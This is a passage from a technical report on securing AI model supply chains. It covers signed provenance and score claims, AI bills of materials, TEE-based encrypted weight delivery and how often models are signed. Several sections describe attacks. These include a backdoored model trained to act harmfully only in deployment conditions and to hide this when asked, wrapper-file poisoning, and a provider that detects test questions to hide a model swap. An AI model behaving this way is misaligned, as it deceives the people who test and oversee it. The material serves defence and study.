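| Property | "This model scored 82% on this test" | Anyone who ran the test on this exact model | The score, if it can get the test and run the model |

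A deployer may trust a signer more on some claims than on others. A hospital might believe Example Labs about how it trained a model but want an independent laboratory's signature on the model's medical test scores.

The coalition also sees value in one signed claim at the end of training and another at publication. If the two digests differ, somebody changed the model in between.

Provenance claims are the hardest to check. If the dataset is public, the hospital can hash it and confirm that it matches the claim. But the hospital can rarely repeat the training, so it can't tell whether Example Labs trained on that dataset, or whether it also used a second one that it left off the list.

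Property claims are easier to test, though often only roughly. Suppose Example Labs claims a score of 82% on medical questions that it keeps secret so that nobody can train on them. The hospital writes 500 similar questions of its own. If the claim is true, the hospital's score will typically differ from 82% by about

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. A score of 80% would fit the claim. A score of 70% would mean that the claim is false or that the hospital's questions are harder.

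A property claim can also be true but misleading. Example Labs could run the test with 20 different sets of instructions and sign only the best result. The claim is stronger evidence if it identifies the test, its settings and the model's digest, and if someone other than the publisher ran the test.

### Build records, bills of materials and Content Credentials

Software developers had formats for such claims before anyone applied them to models. One is part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that includes a format for build records. Each record identifies the finished file by its digest and lists the build system, the build instructions and the inputs. Google (2023) proposed treating a training run as a build, with data and code as inputs and weights as the output. At SLSA's higher levels, the build system writes and signs the record itself, so a single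 engineer can't easily fake one.

SLSA also has a format for a verification summary, in which a checker examines a file's records and signs the result. A deployer that trusts the checker can rely on the summary without reading every record.

These records are rare for models. The abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF (2026) conference in October describes models as still outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials. That description is fair for provenance but slightly too broad overall, because every OMS signature contains an in-toto statement. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI still listed signed provenance claims as a future feature of the model-signing library.

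A bill of materials is a parts list, which software developers borrowed from manufacturing. The two main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), ordinary software bills of materials don't capture important details about datasets and models, such as where the data came from or how many rounds of training a model went through.

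In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. Its seven groups of fields cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model includes its producer, digest, licence, known limitations and the model it was fine-tuned from. Whoever writes the list also signs it, and that doesn't have to be the model's producer. If an auditor wrote a list for somebody else's model, the signature would show who wrote the list, not that the producer agrees with it.

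Such a list is mainly useful when something goes wrong. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a hospital can search its lists for models trained on it. But the lists help only if someone searches them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document calls a bill of materials by itself "not sufficient" and recommends that organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

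*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares a list of security evidence field by field with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. Neither format has an explicit place for the rules that restrict how a program loads the model, or for the results of probing the model while it runs.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where photos and videos come from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to models. A model's credential can give the digest and location of each file and list the training data as an "ingredient". For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the base model and the new training data. A generated image's credential can refer to the credential of the model that made it, so a viewer can trace the image back to the model and its data.

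The guidance leaves some of this for later, including how to attach model cards and training settings. One of its sample records labels a digest as SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced different files with the same digest. Publishers who copy the sample should change it to SHA-256. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, as the other formats do.

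### Atlas and a gate for incoming models

In all these formats, a dishonest company can sign a false account of its own training. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose having the hardware vouch for part of the account. Their system is meant for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider they don't fully trust, and it works as follows:

1. A program attached to the training system hashes everything that goes in, including the data and any base model.
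2. The training runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator.
3. When training ends, the program hashes the new model and signs a record with a key generated in the TEE.
4. The record goes into a public log.

Each record also contains the digest of the record for every input it used, so nobody can change an old record unnoticed. For a fine-tuned model, this gives:

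new record = Sign(TEE key, input digests || output digest || software details || H(base model's record))

A verifier first checks the signatures and file digests, then checks the hardware attestation, and then follows the chain back as far as its own rules require.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype from existing parts: Kubeflow to manage machine-learning jobs, Intel's TDX for the TEE, C2PA records, and a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log. They tested it by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a small language model from 2018. Training took less than 8% longer, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half.

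The paper calls these measurements preliminary, and its security analysis argues from the design instead of reporting attacks on the prototype. For convenience, the prototype ran the verifier in the same component that collected the records, whereas a real verifier should be independent of the company it checks. The biggest gap is that large models train on graphics processors, for which hardware attestation was still a problem when the paper appeared. Even a finished version would record which data a publisher trained on without detecting whether that data was poisoned.

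Hardware can also support property claims. Spoczynski and colleagues cite Laminator, a system that uses a TEE to produce verifiable statements about a model's properties. A hospital that can't repeat a test itself could then rely on more than the publisher's word.

Tan and colleagues, who proposed the claims about training described in the previous section, focus on how a deployer uses them. They propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model coming into the deployer's systems from outside. Besides claims about training, the gate reads release claims, which cover the file format, any included code, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs.

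In their example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and comes in a format that can run code. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team can then repackage the model in a safer format or ask for a signature. A company with a tool that monitors running programs can also load the model in isolation and block it if it tries to contact an outside server.

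Unlike Atlas, the gate is untested. Tan and colleagues plan to try it on a compromised software package, known malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. Their proposed measure of coverage counts the attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the false alarms they also plan to count will matter just as much.

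### Harmful models with valid signatures

A publisher can sign a backdoored model, a file that runs harmful code, or a false test score, and each signature will be valid.

Many PyTorch models still use the pickle format, which can run code when the file is opened. If a publisher signs a pickle file that contains harmful code, the signature guarantees only that the code arrives unaltered.

A model can also be harmful without containing any code. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an open model to take a harmful action in conditions typical of real deployments but absent from an ordinary chat test. The behaviour was in the weights, which were stored in Safetensors files that loaded safely and contained nothing for a malware scanner to detect. The model otherwise answered normally, and its answers didn't reveal the behaviour when the researchers asked about it.

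Employees of the security company JFrog ran this laboratory demonstration on one fairly small model. But a model that is safe to load may still be unsafe to run, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the demonstration. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend restricting what a model can access and monitoring its actions from outside. They also want better evidence of where weights come from, which signatures can provide.

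### Signing only part of a release

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng measured what happens when a signature doesn't cover the small files around a model. They left the weights of 15 models unchanged and altered two text files: a wrapper script, which prepares the model's input and formats its output, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The change took effect only when both files were present, so a scanner that examined them separately could easily miss it. The effect was deliberately harmless, usually a visible banner added to the answer.

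Without any defence, the change showed up in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. With a signature that covered the weights but not the two text files, it still showed up in 73% to 82%. The signature probably didn't cause this drop, because checking the weights can't stop an unsigned script from running. The paper attributes figures below 100% to the way the tests displayed, read and filtered the answers.

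Signing the whole release and checking all of it blocks the attack, because the altered wrapper no longer matches its signed digest. This follows from how signatures work, and the researchers argued it but did not measure it. The defense assumes that the signer is honest.

Arif, Lou and Zheng also built a check for companies whose wrappers change after release. Each time the model answers, the software compares the wrapper's digest with a trusted one and logs which wrapper it used. In their tests, the check stopped the attack and added less than 0.5% to the response time. It ignores differences in spacing and comments. If the trusted copy is itself malicious, however, it will still pass the check.

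### Tracing and withdrawing a bad model

Signatures can't keep bad models out, but their supporters stress that they help after somebody discovers one. Suppose a hospital finds that a signed model from MedTune, the company from the previous section, gives dangerous advice about one drug. The hospital can search its servers for the model's digest, remove every copy and send the digest to other hospitals. If MedTune also signed provenance claims, investigators can use them to look for the training data or the step that caused the fault, and to warn users of any models derived from the faulty one.

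Deployers can then trust MedTune's later claims less or reject them, though the company may say that an intruder used its account. The Coalition for Secure AI considers this flexibility an advantage over stricter systems, because each deployer decides whom to trust and can change its mind quickly.

This threat deters only signers who have a reputation to lose. A criminal who signs with a new, free account loses nothing when deployers block it and can open another the same day. The penalty also comes after the harm, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for years.

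A signature can help a publisher show that somebody else altered its model, but if the original files were faulty, the same signature is evidence that the publisher released them. So the coalition seems wrong to write that signing makes publishers immune to claims of negligence or liability.

### What safer formats, scanners and tests add

Safetensors files hold numbers and short descriptions, so loading them shouldn't run any code. This removes the danger of pickle files, but there could still be a backdoor in the weights, a malicious chat template or a Python script in the same folder. A supposedly safe format can also have flaws. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes one disclosed in early 2025 in the format of Keras, a widely used machine-learning library. A model file could run an attacker's code during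 loading even with the library's safe mode on.

The same case shows how scanners fall behind, since most look for patterns from known attacks. After the disclosure, Hugging Face added rules from one of its scanning partners, but other scanners on the hub still missed such files weeks later. Stricter tools can block harmless models. One that limits what pickle files may do while loading blocked more than 20% of them.

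Digregorio and colleagues suggest monitoring what a model does to the computer instead of inspecting its file. Programs that load and run models need only a narrow range of actions, such as reading the model's files. The researchers' tool records requests to the operating system while a model loads, answers or trains, and reports any that don't belong in that phase. In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, it missed no attacks and raised no false alarms.

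The result for false alarms is more convincing than the one for missed attacks because it rests on tens of thousands of models. Researchers can count missed attacks only among files they know to be malicious, and they had far fewer of those. The tool can also detect only attacks on the computer, and only those that happen during monitoring. It would miss a poisoned model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug, because such a model makes no unusual request to the operating system.

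Only tests of the model's behaviour can catch a wrong dose, and only if a tester asks about that drug. The model in Haryati and Zychlinski's experiment would have passed a test in an ordinary chat window. Deployers should therefore test a model with the tools, permissions and instructions it will have when deployed.

A signature makes such tests more useful by tying the results to one exact version of the model. A hospital that has tested a model can sign a property claim containing the model's digest. Its servers can then refuse any version the hospital hasn't tested, including a newer one with a valid signature from the publisher.

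## Encrypted weights and approved hardware

Because a signature can't stop a customer from copying a model, publishers of closed models usually keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Many customers would rather process sensitive data on machines they control. NVIDIA proposes a design meant to satisfy both sides. The publisher delivers encrypted weights, and the customer's hardware can decrypt them only while it runs software the publisher has approved.

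### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Suppose Example Labs encrypts its weights W with a secret key k and sends the hospital the result:

C = Encrypt(k, W)

Someone who steals the encrypted weights C from a disk or intercepts them on the network can't use them without the key k. A model server can't use C directly either, because it has to multiply the unencrypted weights by numbers that represent the user's text. It therefore calculates W = Decrypt(k, C) first and keeps W in memory, unencrypted, for as long as it runs.

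On a normal server, the administrator controls the operating system, which can read the memory of every program on the machine. An administrator at the hospital could copy W from memory, or find k there and decrypt C later. If the hospital rents its servers, the cloud company's staff could do the same through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A single copy would end Example Labs' control over the model, as the LLaMA leak ended Meta's.

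### What a trusted execution environment protects

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can turn a whole virtual machine into a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated from the operator of the physical machine. As Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data.

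Large models run on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those processors too. NVIDIA's recent data-centre graphics processors have a confidential mode that encrypts the data they exchange with the main processor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes this built-in support from a second approach, which connects the main processor's TEE to the accelerator.

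Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the graphics processor's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that a firewall blocks outside access to this memory and that the data in it is not encrypted. The speed tests fit Yin and Wang's description better, since calculations that stay inside the graphics processor barely slow down.

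### What happens when one component changes

Example Labs also needs to know which software is running inside the TEE, because a program there could write the decrypted weights to a disk. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and its firmware hash each component and add it to a running record called a measurement:

new measurement = H(old measurement || H(next component))

The processor later signs the final measurement as part of its hardware attestation. Real processors keep several such records, but one is enough to show how they work. Suppose a hospital administrator alters the model server so that it saves the weights. The measurements below are invented and shortened:

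| Component loaded | Measurement in the approved system | Measurement with the altered server |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| Operating system | a90c | a90c |
| Model server | 2f77 | **d318** |
| Security settings | 86e2 | **0b5f** |

Both systems have the same security settings, but their last measurements differ because each measurement includes the one before it. Example Labs expects 86e2 and receives 0b5f, so it withholds the key. The administrator can't just report 86e2 instead, because the processor must sign the report.

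A legitimate change, such as a firmware update that fixes a security hole, also stops the hospital's server from getting the key until Example Labs approves the new measurement. If a publisher is slow to approve updates, its customers have a reason to delay installing them.

### Releasing the key, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a Kubernetes cluster in 12 steps. The version here combines some of them and adds a detail about how the key is sent, taken from the Weight Custody Manifest, a format described below.

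1. Example Labs signs a container image with its model server, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which measurements and hardware it accepts.
2. The hospital's cluster fetches the encrypted weights and starts the model server in a protected virtual machine, which the hardware measures.
3. A program inside the virtual machine asks a key service for the model key. The service replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
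4. The program generates a temporary key pair. The main processor signs the measurement, the nonce and a digest of the temporary public key. The graphics processor supplies signed evidence about its own state.
5. The key service checks the signatures and the certificates that lead back to the chip makers, then compares the evidence with the policy.
6. If everything passes, the service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it.
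7. The program decrypts the model key and then the weights, all in protected memory, and the server begins answering requests.

The main processor's evidence and the service's reply are therefore:

evidence = Sign(processor's key, measurement || nonce || H(temporary public key))

reply = Encrypt(temporary public key, model key)

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing valid evidence recorded earlier. The temporary key protects against an attacker who passes the nonce to an approved machine elsewhere and forwards that machine's evidence. The service would accept the evidence, but only the approved machine could decrypt the reply.

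The key service also rejects evidence that shows unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a withdrawn certificate. Whoever runs the service can release the key to anyone, so Example Labs should run it itself or choose a third party it trusts. If the hospital ran it, the hospital's administrators could give themselves the key.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among the parties as follows:

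| Party | What it controls | What it should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Weights, model server and approved measurements | The customer's stored data and logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, where answers go and what the logs keep | Unencrypted weights and the model key |
| Operator of the machines | Servers, network, storage and firmware | Weights, the model key and decrypted memory |

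A TEE keeps the weights secret but can't keep the service available, because the operator can still switch the machine off or block its network connection.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft format for the publisher's conditions. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), an OPAQUE executive says that existing products protect the customer from the model, while this one "protects the model from the customer".

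The manifest identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the approved model servers, and specifies the hardware evidence that the key service must require. The model's builder and a custodian who runs the key service both sign it. It can also refer to an OMS signature, so that it connects the weights to their publisher.

The key service has to fix in advance which manifest it accepts. Otherwise the hospital could write a manifest that approves an altered server, sign it with its own keys, and submit it with the request.

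Authorisation expires unless the protected software renews it at an interval set by the parties. If renewal fails, the software has to stop answering and erase its copy of the key. With a one-hour interval, Example Labs could cut off a customer within about an hour. This requires a clock that the customer can't turn back. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by the same executive, also warns that a status change in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has left memory.

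The public demonstration tests only the decision to release a key. It presents an approved measurement and receives the key, then presents a changed measurement and is refused. Both requests run inside one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence, a placeholder key, and no real TEE or weights. The 91 public tests have similar limits, since they use invented root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor.

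OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. This is stronger evidence than the demonstration, but it comes from the maker. For now, the manifest is a clear way to write down the conditions, and a publisher would have to run its own tests of the protection on the hardware it plans to use.

### Encrypted models in KServe

KServe, the model-serving system discussed earlier, has added support for encrypted models. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, its storage initializer recognises files in JWE, a standard format for encrypted data, and decrypts them inside a TEE. It handles loose files from cloud storage or a hub, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model as a container image.

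Decrypting a model doesn't show that it is the right one. Someone with access to the encryption key could encrypt an altered model, and an old version with a known fault would also decrypt. The hospital still needs to check a signature or a pinned digest. If the publisher's manifest lists the unencrypted files, this check has to run inside the TEE after decryption.

Other companies offer similar systems. Alibaba Cloud documents a service that releases model keys only after checking the hardware and software. A talk at the CC Summit (2026) in June presented a design that combines KServe with protected containers and called it ready for production. Some of the parts are still under trial. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, for example, lists Red Hat's support for confidential graphics processors as a technology preview.

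### Gemini on a customer's own server

Google already sells closed weights for use on customers' premises. It announced the plan in April 2025 in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025), and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the release that August.

Google Cloud documents the version for sites with an internet connection. The customer first buys a specific Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and two Intel CPUs, configured exactly as Google specifies. The customer then gives Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The documentation lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs inside protected virtual machines.

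The server has to stay connected to Google so that Google can keep verifying the protected machines and their software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google also offers Gemini on an air-gapped system, which the US government has authorised for Secret and Top Secret work. That system has no outside connection, so it must limit use of the weights in some other way.

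The market has grown since. At Dell's 2026 conference, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on newer Dell servers and said models from SpaceXAI would follow. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists Deepgram, which protects the weights of its speech models this way on customers' premises. These pages, which come from companies selling the products, show that publishers are willing to deliver closed weights under such conditions, but not how many customers have accepted them or whether anyone has tried to extract the weights.

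### What the protection costs in speed

Slowdowns measured in 2026 range from almost none to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models at Anonym, a part of Mozilla. The first piece of an answer took 22% longer to arrive from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one. Total output fell by 15% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger, measured against normal speed. The study reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the lost output by the slower, protected speed.

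| Graphics processor | Workload | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Two models, fixed rate of requests | 15% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| B200 | Large model on four or eight processors, well configured | 1.5% to about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | One processor, standard software | 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Training on eight processors | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
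| B300 | Several models, default settings | 13% to 27% | Yin and Wang |

Nearly all of the slowdown comes from transferring data. On the B300, multiplying large matrices ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but a single program could send data to the graphics processor at only a fifth of the usual rate. Each transfer passes through an encrypted staging area, and transfers that would normally overlap run one at a time.

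Protection slows small, frequent messages the most. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent about 181 separate commands to the graphics processor for each step of an answer. The program took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and launched it as one unit, the slowdown was only 4%.

Yin and Wang recovered more than half of the speed lost to protection by turning off one feature of vLLM, a popular model server. The feature prepares the next step while vLLM is still collecting the results of the last one, which saves time only if transfers can overlap. With the feature on, protection cut output from 4,522 to 3,550 pieces of text per second, a loss of 21%. Turning the feature off raised output to 4,104, 9% below normal.

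Starting a server can also be slow. A 59-gigabyte model took 287 seconds to load into a protected B300 with the default software. Yin and Wang cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by opening several connections to the graphics processor in advance and loading the model through all of them at once.

NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal speed, which matches the best results on the B200 but not the results with default settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and so have a reason to present the technology favorably, though they also published the poor results. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones. A hospital with an H100 could start by reserving 15% to 25% more capacity, as Wang and colleagues advise, and then measure its own workload.

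Newer hardware should reduce communication overhead. Intel's TDX Connect would let a protected virtual machine exchange data with a graphics processor more directly, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential processors don't support it yet.

### Showing a remote user which model is running

Hardware attestation can also help remote users check which model a company is running. A company that advertises a large model could secretly answer with a smaller or more heavily quantized one to save money. Users see only text, and signed model files on the company's website don't show what its servers have loaded.

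Google Cloud describes a service whose software generates a key pair inside a trusted execution environment and includes the public key in its hardware attestation. The user's software checks the attestation, then encrypts each question with that key. Only the protected program that produced the attestation can read the question, so the company can't show a valid attestation from one machine and process the question on another.

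This identifies the software but not necessarily the model, because servers usually load the weights after the standard measurements. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and add their digest to the evidence:

evidence = Sign(processor's key, measurement || nonce || H(public key || digest of weights))

For an open model, the user can compare the digest with the publisher's signed manifest. The digest of a closed model means little by itself, but it can show that the service still runs the version an auditor tested. The user also has to know that the measured program hashes the same weights it uses, which requires either published code or an auditor who has read the code.

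### Testing the answers instead

A user can look for a substituted model without any special hardware by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. Suppose both models answer a share p of questions correctly, and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing a difference d between their scores, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model gets its own random set of questions, each set needs about this many:

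n ≈ 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

When p is 80%, detecting a gap of four percentage points takes about 1,600 questions. Detecting a gap of half a point, which a well-made quantized copy might show, takes about 100,000. Comparing the models' probabilities for each possible next word can take far fewer questions, but the service has to reveal those probabilities.

These tests take little effort when the model is open and the substitution is crude. They are much weaker against a company that recognises the test questions and sends only those to the real model. If the model is closed, the user normally has no trusted copy to compare with. Hardware attestation covers every answer from the protected server, including the ones nobody tests.

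### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof would let the service show that an answer came from weights with a particular digest, without revealing the weights. The user wouldn't have to trust a chip maker, and an attack on the hardware couldn't produce a false proof.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, the training system cited by Liu and Sharma in 2026 could need about 13 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 8 billion weights. The figure doesn't carry over directly to an online service, because answering a question takes a different amount of calculation, but the service would need a new proof for every answer. By contrast, a well-configured TEE slows the server by a few per cent. Proofs are more realistic for small models, or for occasional audits where somebody can wait for the result.

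### Attacks on the hardware

NVIDIA doesn't claim that its design stops side-channel or physical attacks. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from traces such as how long an operation takes, so NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts precise timers and performance-recording tools. In a physical attack, someone tampers with the machine, for example by recording the signals between a processor and its memory. Researchers have published attacks of both kinds on commercial TEEs.

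Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of TEEs, because the hospital, which Example Labs wants to guard against, has the machine in its own building for years. The worst result would be an attacker stealing a processor's signing key. The attacker could then sign false evidence on an ordinary computer, receive the model key and decrypt the weights there. Pogorelec points out that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether the key that made it has already been extracted. The attacker would still have the weights even if the processor's certificate were later withdrawn.

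Publishers can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to machines they have individually approved, so that a signing key stolen from some other processor is useless. Google already collects each server's identification numbers, which would make a list of approved machines possible. But an approved customer could still attack the approved machine.

An attacker may not need to break the hardware. If the approved model server has a bug that lets a user read its memory, or a function that exports the weights, its measurement will still be correct. Servers with several graphics processors have another gap. On the B300, the operator's software controls the network that connects the processors, and Yin and Wang found that the customer can't verify that software or its routing settings through hardware attestation.

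Given these limits, a TEE protects well against a curious administrator or an employee who copies disks, but much less well against a government or rival company with a laboratory and a strong reason to want the weights.

### Dependence on the chip maker

The key service relies on the processor's certificates, so it depends on the companies that issue them. If a chip maker lost control of its root key, or a government forced it to cooperate, false evidence could look genuine. Using two manufacturers doesn't remove the problem because, as Intel explains, trust in the graphics processor relies on the main processor's TEE. A failure in either could expose the weights.

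Customers still depend on NVIDIA after the sale. According to Red Hat, NVIDIA runs the online service that stores the expected firmware measurements for its graphics processors and checks evidence against them. Intel lets customers run the checking program locally, but that program still gets its reference data from NVIDIA. A long outage of NVIDIA's service could therefore stop protected servers from starting, even if the systems at the hospital, Example Labs and the key service were all working.

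### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking many questions and training another model on the answers. Encryption can't prevent this, because the customer is supposed to receive the answers. The protected B300 in Yin and Wang's tests could produce about 350 million pieces of text a day, so a customer could collect a large training set in a few weeks.

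The publisher may also find this harder to notice on the customer's premises. A company that hosts its own model can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, but NVIDIA's design deliberately keeps the customer's data and logs from the publisher. Example Labs could build a limit on the number of answers into its measured server, and the hospital couldn't remove the limit without losing the key. But a limit low enough to prevent copying might also interfere with ordinary work.

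### What the customer gives up

A hospital that runs an encrypted model is less independent than one that has downloaded an open model. The publisher can refuse to renew the key, and a government could order it to refuse, so a model in the hospital's own building could stop working as suddenly as Fable 5 did. An accident could also stop the model. If builders cut the hospital's internet cable at 14:00, Google's system would shut the model down shortly after 14:30, even though the server was working normally.

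The hospital also can't inspect the weights or attach its usual debugging tools to the protected software, so it has to trust a closed program with patient records. NVIDIA's design limits the danger by letting the customer control which network addresses the program can reach and what the logs keep. For sensitive uses, NVIDIA suggests an outside audit or a review of the source code.

The parties can negotiate how long the software can run before it must renew its authorisation. A hospital would want weeks, so that the model keeps working through a long network failure. Example Labs would want minutes, because a customer it has cut off can keep using the model until the current authorisation expires.

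## How often models are signed and checked, and what official rules require

Few publishers say they sign their models, even though signing, unlike encrypting a model for a customer's machine, needs no special hardware. The most thorough counts are several years old and cover an older kind of signature, and nobody has published a count for 2026.

### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores each model in a git repository, and publishers can sign each recorded change, called a commit, with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined the histories of 63,182 model repositories, copied in August 2022, and found signed commits in only 132 of them (0.21%). Signing was also rare among the 199 organisations that had proved their identity to Hugging Face, only two of which had a repository with a signed commit.

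Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software. They counted signatures from 2015 to 2023 and tested whether each one was valid. To follow publishers' habits over time, they kept only packages with at least five versions, or five commits on Hugging Face. They also left out gated models, which made up 0.9% of the hub. These are the results for 2023:

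| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and 296 of those signatures were valid. The share is lower than in 2022 because it counts individual commits instead of repositories with at least one signed commit, so the difference isn't evidence that signing declined.

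Some of the validity figures are too low because the researchers rejected a Maven signature if its key had expired by the time of the study, even if the key was valid when the publisher signed. For Hugging Face, they had to rely on the site's own verification results because it doesn't publish its users' public keys.

Programmers sign ordinary source code far more often than they sign AI models. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of the 5.87 billion commits in a large archive of public code. Many of these signatures were probably automatic, because GitHub signs changes that people make through its website.

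### Why a signed commit is not a signed model

A signed commit shows who made one change to a repository. Suppose Example Labs uploads its weights in a signed commit, and an intruder later edits the chat template in an unsigned one. The hub still marks the first commit as verified, but anyone who downloads the latest version gets the intruder's template.

A signature on the newest commit would give better protection, because each commit contains a digest of the whole folder. But git normally computes this digest with SHA-1, an outdated hash function. Many users also download a model's files without the git history, so they have no commit to check. An OMS signature lists the files directly and is distributed with them, so it still works after somebody copies the model to another hub.

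Users who have the history may still be unable to find the signer's key. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user explains that git's signature-checking command gives different results from the Hugging Face website because some public keys aren't available. The reply was that the hub had discussed publishing them but had no date for it. Schorlemmer and colleagues also asked Hugging Face for access to the keys, and its engineers declined. Without the key, a user has to rely on the hub's signature check, which gives little protection against someone who has broken into the hub.

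### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has the clearest record of signing models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge beside these models, which include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check that copy's signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA released the copy, not that Meta made the original weights.

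IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break existing uses. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach that Kaggle, Google's hub, has tried. A publisher uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle automatically signs it under the publisher's Kaggle identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. The article calls this both an integration and an experiment with a prototype, so it isn't evidence that Kaggle now signs every upload.

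Automatic signing leaves publishers with almost no work, but it relies on the hub to confirm its own users' identities, so an intruder who controlled Kaggle's login system could sign as any user.

Hugging Face relies mainly on safeguards other than signing. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), it scans every upload for malware and leaked secrets, and gives badges to organisations that have proved their identity. ModelScope, a Chinese hub, had no scanning of its own. These measures can catch known malicious code and expose impostors, but they would not reveal that someone had replaced a genuine company's weights.

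NVIDIA, which signs models in its own catalogue, may soon own Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion, and promised that it would remain open to every model builder. NVIDIA's experience with its own catalogue might make signing on Hugging Face more likely, but signing one company's models is much easier than persuading millions of other publishers to sign theirs.

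No one has published a figure for how many of the hub's three million models have an OMS signature, or a survey of whether the major open-weight publishers, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, sign their releases. A deployer has to check each model for a signature file.

### Signing without checking

Even less is known about how many deployers check signatures. Sigstore's log records each signing, but a check on a deployer's own machine leaves no public record. Checks at download are still manual, as *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* noted.

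NVIDIA leaves much of the checking to users. Under its instructions, they have to install the checking library, download the model and its signature separately, fetch a certificate and run a command. The certificate also comes from NGC's own web service, so users should keep their first copy, as they should with the root certificate for NVIDIA's agent skills.

Ordinary software has the same problem. In October 2026, Ryan tested 25 package managers, which are tools that install software. Each ran in a container, and all its downloads passed through a program that inserted malicious code into genuine packages. An attack counted as successful if that code ran. Ryan assumed that the attacker controlled the public servers but not any private signing keys.

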